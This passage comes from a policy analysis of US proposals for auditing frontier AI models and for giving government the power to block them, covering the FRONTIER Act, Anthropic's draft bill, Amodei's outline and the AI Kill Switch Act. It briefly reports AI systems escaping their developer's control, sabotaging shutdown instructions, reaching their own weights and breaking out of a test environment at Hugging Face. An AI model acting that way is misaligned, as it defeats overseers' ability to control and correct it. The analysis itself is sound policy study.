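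They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, though the figures are very uncertain, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. So a law passed in 2027 could require an audit that catches a careless company, but probably not one that reliably catches a dishonest one.

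### Why private auditors

Dean Ball, who joined Ben Buchanan in the May 2026 call for mandatory audits, co-wrote the paper. The two men asked for audits of developers' safety claims, which is a fairly modest request. Such an audit checks whether the company is telling the truth, so the government doesn't first have to decide how safe a model should be. Like Buchanan, Ball has ties to the industry. A note in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists him as now working at OpenAI.

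Supporters of private auditing usually begin by arguing that governments lack expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists and to adapt when models change. CAISI's loss of a director after about three months is consistent with this. But the paper's evidence that outside testing improves safety comes partly from CAISI and UK AISI, government bodies that found problems before release, which developers then fixed. Government testers can evidently do good work, but it is unclear whether they can do enough of it. The same is true of private auditors, because few people anywhere are qualified.

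Supporters also point out that an audit covers the company's conduct and can continue all year. These are advantages over a one-off model review, but they don't depend on who conducts the examination. Federal bank examiners already inspect conduct, and at the largest banks they do it more or less permanently. Congress could tell an agency to do the same with AI developers.

Competition is an argument for using private auditors rather than a government agency. One firm can specialise in biology and another in computer security, and a lead auditor can hire both. A developer or regulator can also replace a firm that does poor work, which isn't possible with an agency such as the NSA. But firms may also compete by being lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

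Distance from politics may be the best reason to require independent audits, given the government's uneven treatment of Fable 5 and the White House's informal reporting line into CAISI. The paper argues that private auditing keeps any single institution from controlling the oversight of AI. A president who dislikes a company would find it harder to arrange a bad audit than a bad government review. The separation isn't complete, because the government has to license the auditors and can threaten to revoke their licences. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and want private firms to conduct the audits and public bodies to set the rules, accredit the firms and punish negligent ones.

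### Why make audits compulsory

Developers can already hire auditors, but under a voluntary system careful companies spend money and time on audits while a careless competitor makes the same safety claims without one. The public remains exposed to risks from the company that declined. Brundage and colleagues make this case for wide participation, although their eight recommended next steps rely on accreditation, insurance and government purchasing and don't include a general legal duty to undergo an audit.

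Making audits mandatory may make them worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they seek an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. They could both be right, since an audit is less useful when the company is reluctant, but the companies that most need one are the least likely to volunteer. The law should make the minimum demanding, which depends on the standard and on the auditor's right to look beyond the documents the company offers.

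Miranda Bogen, O'Shaughnessy's colleague, raises a different problem. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up, and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. An audit report may embarrass a developer, worry its customers or raise its insurance premiums, but if none of that works, the developer can carry on as before.

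### An audit the developer must pass

One way to give auditors' findings legal force is to bar developers from releasing a model until a licensed auditor finds that it meets a public standard. Sexton's Third Way memo leaves this option open. European law already has a similar requirement for higher-risk medical devices, which certification bodies, many of them private, must approve before sale.

The argument for mandatory audits is that they reduce the competitive pressure to release unsafe models. A company that suspects its new model is unsafe loses customers if it waits and its rivals don't, so even well-meaning executives have a reason to go ahead. If every large developer has to pass the same audit, each loses fewer customers by being cautious. The developer would also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for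 its intended use. The auditor would look for flaws in it, and a company that couldn't explain why its model was safe would have to delay the release until it could.

Timing makes it hard to require that models pass an audit before release. A three-week AAL-1 audit is quick enough to complete before every launch, but it relies on the company's own statements, which are a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and developers release new frontier models every few months. This requirement would therefore work best with auditors who are already inside the company and have examined most of the evidence before the model is finished. Continuous auditing becomes more necessary as legal control over release gets stricter.

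### What the states require

Illinois has gone furthest toward mandatory audits. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. Many people in the field would like the audits to start sooner, but the 2028 date gives auditors time to hire staff.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't appear to require audits. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the independent audit requirement as the main difference between the Illinois bill and the similar transparency laws in New York and California.

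California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

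In autumn 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws that may help. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ the auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. As Jefferson Public Radio describes them, both laws regulate the auditors. Neither seems to require a developer to hire one, so they leave open which companies would be audited, how often, and what would happen to a company that failed.

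Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, in November, whether California should set standards for adequate audits and whether the most powerful developers should have to host embedded evaluators. California is in effect developing an auditing profession before deciding whether to require audits. Illinois has imposed the requirement first, so the two states may end up relying on each other's laws.

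### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would go well beyond any of the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. The largest developers would undergo two separate audits. In one, auditors would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. In the other, they would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

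| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Auditor | A third party with proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | An independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
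| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| After a bad finding | The auditor recommends improvements; the government can sue over breaches of the framework, for up to $1 million a day | The developer must say what it will do, and the auditor judges whether that is enough |

Developers below these thresholds would face neither audit, although anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says this limits the bill to the handful of companies building the most powerful models. But a developer with no wealthy parent company could spend billions on a dangerous model, use it only internally, and earn too little revenue to be audited. The Commerce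 Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois and has the weakness of any audit that measures a company against its own promises. The bill reduces this weakness by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the compliance auditor wouldn't need a federal licence.

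The adequacy assessment is more ambitious. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed methods and its staff's qualifications. The developer would then hire the firm and give it access to unredacted records, systems and personnel. The firm would have to examine the developer's internal use of models as well as its releases. The risks covered by the assessment include a model escaping its developer's control, which the American AI Security Act omits.

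The auditor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the auditor would have another seven to give an opinion on them. If a change in a model undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to report that.

The hard part of an audit is judging whether a developer's safeguards are acceptable. Under the bill, they are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Drug regulators make roughly the same judgment about medicines, but an auditor might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, which no test result can settle.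 Since applicants propose their own methods, two licensed firms could examine the same developer and disagree, unless the Under Secretary's minimum rules are very specific.

Auditors would have mixed incentives. A firm would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. That's a good reason to be strict. But the bill also protects licensed firms from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would audit a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for auditors, but they want it to depend on following established best practices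 and warn against leaving a gap in liability. The bill gives immunity to any firm that held a licence at the time, so a careless auditor would face little risk of being held liable.

The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad adequacy report. It penalises a developer that refuses access, hires no auditor or fails to respond to a report. It doesn't directly penalise one that responds but takes no corrective action, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when such action is mandatory. It also doesn't tie the assessments to launches, so a developer could release a model between two reports, and only the separate emergency power would let the government stop it.

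The audit duty would also take at least 18 months to begin if every party uses its full time. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an auditor. The duty would begin later if licensing is slow, and never if no firm qualifies for a licence.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the July text would bar states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting obligations on developers where these concern catastrophic risk. The summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the federal auditing system were slow to start, Illinois might lose a working audit before the federal one began.

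Trahan's November revision would largely remove that problem by overriding only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The recursive self-improvement requirements make sense because a company that uses its models to build better ones may create its greatest risks long before it has anything to release.

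The July version had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs it. Nat Purser, US policy director at Brundage's organisation, AVERI, had concerns about the June draft but called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a competing draft, circulated by Anthropic, that would also require regular outside evaluations. A company may sincerely want mandatory audits and also prefer them to a licensing agency, so these endorsements are weak evidence that the audits would be tough.

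### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised to match the offer. This could give the public something closer to continuous auditing without waiting for Congress. An evaluator with an employee's access could watch decisions as they happened instead of reconstructing them from minutes months later.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month on what independent evaluation should involve. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signers want evaluators to keep full control over what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. Several groups can check one another, so the public doesn't have to depend on the judgement and courage of just one.

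An evaluator with an employee's access might still fall short of AAL-3, which also requires the right to examine any system or decision and funding from a source other than the developer. An ordinary employee has neither. An evaluator who sees a great deal but can't investigate a suspicion in another department would be doing something closer to a long AAL-2 audit.

There is little public evidence so far that either company has carried out its pledge. On November 26, Broadband Breakfast was still describing outside evaluation as something frontier companies "now say they want". No federal law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep the promise, and either could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. The first real sign of progress would be a named evaluator with published terms of access, followed by a public report with findings unfavorable to the company.

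## Proposals that combine auditors with a government power to block

An evaluator inside a company may find that a model is dangerous but have no way to stop its release. Several proposals would have private experts do most of the evaluation but give the government a limited power to block a model.

This division of labour needs fewer officials than a review of every release. Auditors would watch the companies all year, and the government would step in only when an audit found something alarming. A developer with a harmless model wouldn't have to wait for permission, because officials would have to show a specific danger before they could stop a release. However, officials would see little for themselves, so they wouldn't be able to block a dangerous model in time if the auditor missed the danger or reported it late.

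### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill draws on a policy framework that the company released in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the bill, covered companies would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

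Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine each developer and its models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the details. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who noticed such a risk in the second week of a three-month assessment could therefore wait until the end to report it.

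The government could block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves suspension to the Commerce Secretary.

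In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compares the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent workplace dangers. Under US workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary can ask a judge for a temporary order without notifying the employer, and the order lasts up to five days.

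Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, thinks this is far too slow for irreversible mistakes. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also points out that the government's only source of information inside the company may be an evaluator the developer picked.

Cimino says the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, which would go further than many earlier proposals. Developers would also have to report when a model broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems. Both provisions respond to the Hugging Face breach.

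Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces posts in which Bullock says the main weaknesses are the emergency power and the government's almost complete lack of authority to write further rules. He thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. He also sees an honest reason to keep the government's powers narrow, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic has some cause to worry, because the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced the suspension of Fable 5 in June.

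The most damaging criticism is that the bill might leave the government with less power than it has now. According to Politico, the bill would prohibit every other federal department and agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Cimino says the bill doesn't replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. If that's the intention, the text should make that explicit, because a company fighting an export-control order would quote the prohibition in court.

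The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that Congress shouldn't override state law unless it passes a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino has said the changes will make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

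### Amodei's outline of November 30

Six weeks after the leak, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Congress for much more than the draft from Amodei's company would require. He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and he proposes five principles for a federal law.

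1. Developers would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security as the main subjects, and says the regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.
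3. Each developer would have to host embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The fifth principle departs most from the October draft, which lets the government act only when a catastrophe is imminent. Under Amodei's outline, the government could act if the developer's safeguards had fallen behind. It could also intervene before the model existed, when stopping development would be cheaper and there would be no model to steal.

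The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement. A developer couldn't use a new model for research on future models until 60 to 90 days after finishing its training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day version, which exempts safety research. Amodei also says the company has started working with embedded evaluators and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

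The outline also treats state law differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the new rules.

Some safety researchers think the outline is still too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, says in Common Dreams that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

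Bullock liked the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its ideas, since the only federal bill the company has pushed contained almost none of them. He suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### Two drafts in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy says it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The government would have a targeted emergency power to stop models that posed "a serious and immediate danger". That standard sounds easier to meet than Anthropic's $1 billion threshold,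 but it is much vaguer. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September that the bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation on developers to build their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The draft would also override state AI laws. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

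The Senate version reverses the order in Anthropic's draft, which requires Commerce to persuade a judge before it can block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use during the court case and the public bears the risk. Under the Senate version, the model would presumably stay off the market until the developer won, and the developer would lose revenue in the meantime.

The senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. She will have more influence over the result when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

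### A self-regulator on the model of FINRA

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for testing frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed creating one.

FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. It gets no tax money, and its members pay for it, mostly through registration fees, charges on trades, and annual fees based on their revenue and staff numbers.

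The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA closely. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can rewrite the rules itself. It also inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court found, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. A private AI regulator that could block models on its own authority might face the same legal problem.

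A body like this could pay higher salaries than the civil service and update its tests without waiting for Congress. Developers would also find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor if they all had to join. But the FINRA model also requires an agency like the SEC to oversee the body, and Congress has not yet created one with comparable powers over AI. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its funding. An AI body with five large members might get a fifth of its budget from each.

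Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn what they can about a competitor's product.

### Shutting a model down after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working off switch and let the Homeland Security Secretary order its use after an incident. It does not provide for auditors or for review before release. The bill comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

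Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow the Secretary to issue an order. Some involve a loss of control without any damage, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or gaining access to its own weights. The Secretary could also act if unintended behaviour by an AI system caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by disabling one capability or cutting the system's computing power.

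The $100 million trigger is a tenth of the figure in Anthropic's draft, but it applies only after the damage has happened. That may be too late to contain a virus or recall an open-weight model.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems the developer offers to others. It therefore might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

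The bill would still be a useful addition to any of the other proposals, because a court order to halt a model has little effect if the developer cannot reliably halt it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | What the decider must find | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The evaluator reports within 72 hours of finishing; the rest depends on Commerce and the court |
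| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | A regulator | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that have outgrown the safeguards | Possibly before training; new models wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build successors |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside examiners | The government | A serious and immediate danger | An emergency power; the sponsors' announcement gives no deadline |
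| Senate draft | In dispute | The government; the developer can then go to court | That the model is unsafe | The block takes effect before any court case |
| A body with FINRA's powers | The body's own examiners | The body, with appeal to a government agency | That a member probably broke a rule | A contested case can take a year or more; temporary orders are faster |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody; developers report incidents | The Homeland Security Secretary | That a covered incident has happened | A report within 15 days; the developer obeys an order as soon as practicable |

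### Ten days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. An auditor tests the model with its safeguards off, and in three of 20 attempts the model breaks into a copy of an electricity company's network. Nobody knows whether it could do this to a real company whose security staff were watching. The auditor's best guess is a one-in-ten chance that attackers will use the model to do more than $1 billion in damage within a year.

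Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start only when the auditor completes the assessment. If the assessment has three weeks left, the developer can release the model before the auditor has to tell anyone in government. If the auditor finishes the next day and uses the full 72 hours, Commerce hears about the problem six days before release. Its lawyers then have to prepare a case and find a judge who will hear it in time.

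Commerce would probably lose. A cyberattack is on the list of risks and $1 billion is enough damage, but a 10% chance spread over a year doesn't seem imminent. The judge would also have to decide what Commerce needs to prove. If Commerce must show that the disaster is more likely than not, 10% is too low. If it only has to show that a serious risk probably exists, 10% might be enough. The auditor can foresee this and may decide that the finding isn't worth reporting. The model would come out on schedule unless the developer chose to wait.

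Under Amodei's outline, the regulator would ask whether the model had passed a threshold for hacking ability, and three successful break-ins might be enough. The auditor wouldn't have to predict a disaster. The regulator would then ask whether the safeguards had improved to match that ability. If the auditor could easily get the model to attack a network with its safeguards switched on, the regulator could block the release until the developer fixed the problem. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed the model's hacking ability during training and raised it months earlier.

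The outline's approach could also err by holding back a model that would have failed against real defences. The developer would then lose several weeks of sales, and electricity companies would lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses. A statute would have to set the threshold and specify which side has the burden of proof on safeguards. If the regulator has it, a model might still be released after an uncertain finding.

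### Objections and replies

Critics of Anthropic's draft say its thresholds are too high for the government ever to use the power to block. Mowshowitz points out that the Hugging Face breach fell far short of the thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has reached them. Cimino replies that the figures come from California law and that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, though he agrees it's probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

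Past damage is a poor guide here because the draft concerns what a model might do. Borrowing the figures from California is a problem because its law uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. It makes sense to require disclosure of plans only for very large disasters, but less sense to make the government prove that one is about to happen before it can delay a product by a month. Removing the word "imminent" might help more than lowering the dollar figure.

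A second complaint is that AI companies are writing their own rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says the established developers want rules that only they can afford. This doesn't fit the draft very well, since the draft would exempt almost every start-up. In a more serious version of the complaint, reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval.

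Companies know things about their models that legislators need to know, and a clause isn't bad just because a company wrote it. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would slow Anthropic's own research. But several parts of the October draft favour the developer, including the narrow trigger, the ban on action by other agencies and the override of state laws. Congress could use the draft's technical provisions and write the enforcement provisions itself.

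Combined systems may also duplicate work. A developer could face tests by its own staff, an auditor, an embedded evaluator and CAISI, all needing the same engineers' time in the weeks before a launch. Some of this repetition is valuable. If two teams each miss a danger 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they run the same tests, the second team will find little that the first missed. The law should therefore let examiners share routine results and otherwise run different tests, with government testers concentrating on work that needs classified knowledge.

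The last objection is that these bills give one department too much power. Le Pogam says Amodei has thought hard about how to align AI and not at all about how to align the officials who could switch it off. The requirement to convince a judge is a good answer, because an official with a grudge against a company would need evidence, and the company could contest it.

But a judge can't act if the Commerce Department never brings a case. Under Anthropic's draft, a Commerce Secretary who was close to a developer or opposed to regulation could ignore an auditor's warning, and no other agency would be allowed to step in. Congress could let a second agency go to court if Commerce didn't act within a few days, or require Commerce to give its reasons to the relevant congressional committees. Either rule would make a warning harder to ignore, and still no official could block a model alone.

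## The case against requiring approval

Opponents of mandatory approval think developers should be able to release a model without clearance from a government body or an auditor. They mostly accept that some models are dangerous, but they think mandatory approval would cost a lot and prevent little harm. Congress could also guard against vindictive officials by giving them no say over releases.

Daniel Castro argued against requiring approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, which he wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in May 2026. He was responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who had said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are.

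### Objections to approval, and replies

Castro thinks the comparison with drugs is wrong because models are information products, closer to software or publishing. American law usually punishes fraud or defamation after publication and doesn't make authors ask permission first. Former national security officials do have to submit their books for review, and he notes that even this narrow rule has caused years of disputes over delays.

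Unlike a book, a hosted model can carry out an attack when a customer instructs it to. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also points out that governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Encryption is an awkward precedent for both sides. The United States used to require licences to export it, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The speech argument is probably strongest for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, but nobody can withdraw those models after release.

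Delay is a more practical worry. Castro says safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers build new models in months. The American AI Security Act would allow 60 days at most, a much shorter delay. A developer that releases a model every four months, and keeps working during each review, would still release one every four months, but each would come out up to two months later.

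Those two months could matter to people defending computer systems. A hospital could have used the new model to find holes in its own software, while an attacker with a comparable foreign model wouldn't have to wait. The best reply to this objection is to give defenders the model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that in June the company added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries while withholding the model from the public. A review law could permit the same thing. But somebody has to choose the defenders, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

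Another objection is that models change after a review, and De Mooy adds that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. But that's a poor reason to prefer Castro's alternative, since the voluntary tests he supports go out of date just as quickly. And if a reviewer finds on the first day that a model will readily break into a company's network, that finding is still useful after later changes.

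Approval may also favour large firms. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, a cybersecurity compliance company, told TechTarget that established developers can handle a review more easily because they have more resources and more mature security programs. A start-up with one product and six months of cash might not survive a two-month wait. Most of the bills in Congress deal with this by exempting smaller developers. A challenger would still become subject to the rules just as it began to compete with the leaders. By then, though, it would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the review would be one of its smaller expenses.

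Castro's argument about foreign models is harder to answer. Other countries will keep building frontier models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. He thinks American companies would therefore bear the cost of the rules while determined criminals got similar capabilities elsewhere. Congress could apply the rules to every model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, but it couldn't stop people from downloading models from foreign servers.

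Holding back an American model can still give defenders time to repair their systems before every criminal has an equally capable tool. They get up to a year if the best open-weight model is a year behind, but a 60-day review gains them very little if that model is only two months behind. The strength of this objection therefore depends on the size of the gap, which may differ from one danger to another. The security firm AISLE found that open models could detect many of the flaws Mythos found, which suggests the gap is already small for some hacking tasks.

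Castro's best argument is that requiring permission to release a model allows political abuse, because an official can hurt a company by doing nothing. Castro asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could also have held up all of the company's frontier models. The missed-deadline clause in the American AI Security Act, which frustrates supporters of strict review, is a developer's best protection against a hostile administration.

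Sexton's point about Fable 5 applies here too. The government can already hold back a model, so a law with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave a company better protected than it is now. Using private auditors would also somewhat reduce politicians' influence over releases. But requiring an auditor's certificate would still delay releases, and foreign developers could still avoid the requirement.

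### What critics would do instead

Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money for the voluntary testing it already does. Companies may share more with a tester that can't block their product. But a developer can ignore CAISI's findings or withdraw from the program, and the companies that most need testing are the most likely to do so.

Liability would give developers a financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A developer that must pay for all of it faces an expected cost of $100 million, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its expected cost falls to $20 million, and it will spend too little. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap. Liability would also cover updates and internal use without anyone having to review them, but victims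 would have to prove which model caused the harm.

Incident response means detecting harm quickly, reporting it and limiting the damage. A developer might cut off a customer's account within minutes or disable a dangerous feature the same day. De Mooy mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it. Incident response can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, which a review before release can't. But it depends on somebody noticing the harm, and OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents had done at Hugging Face.

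Castro stresses stronger cyber defence above the other alternatives. He argues that advanced AI made systems that were already insecure easier to exploit, so the lasting remedy is to repair them. Attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw whether their model is American, Chinese, reviewed or stolen, so repair is the best answer to the problem of foreign models. However, repairs take time, and some hospitals and utilities run equipment that is hard to update. Better software also offers much less protection against biological weapons.

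Congress could adopt all four measures and require approval as well, so the disagreement is over whether approval adds enough to justify the delay and the political risk. The critics have a reasonable case on cyberattacks but a weaker one on biological weapons, which Castro's essay doesn't discuss.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The United States currently has a voluntary version of government review under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2.

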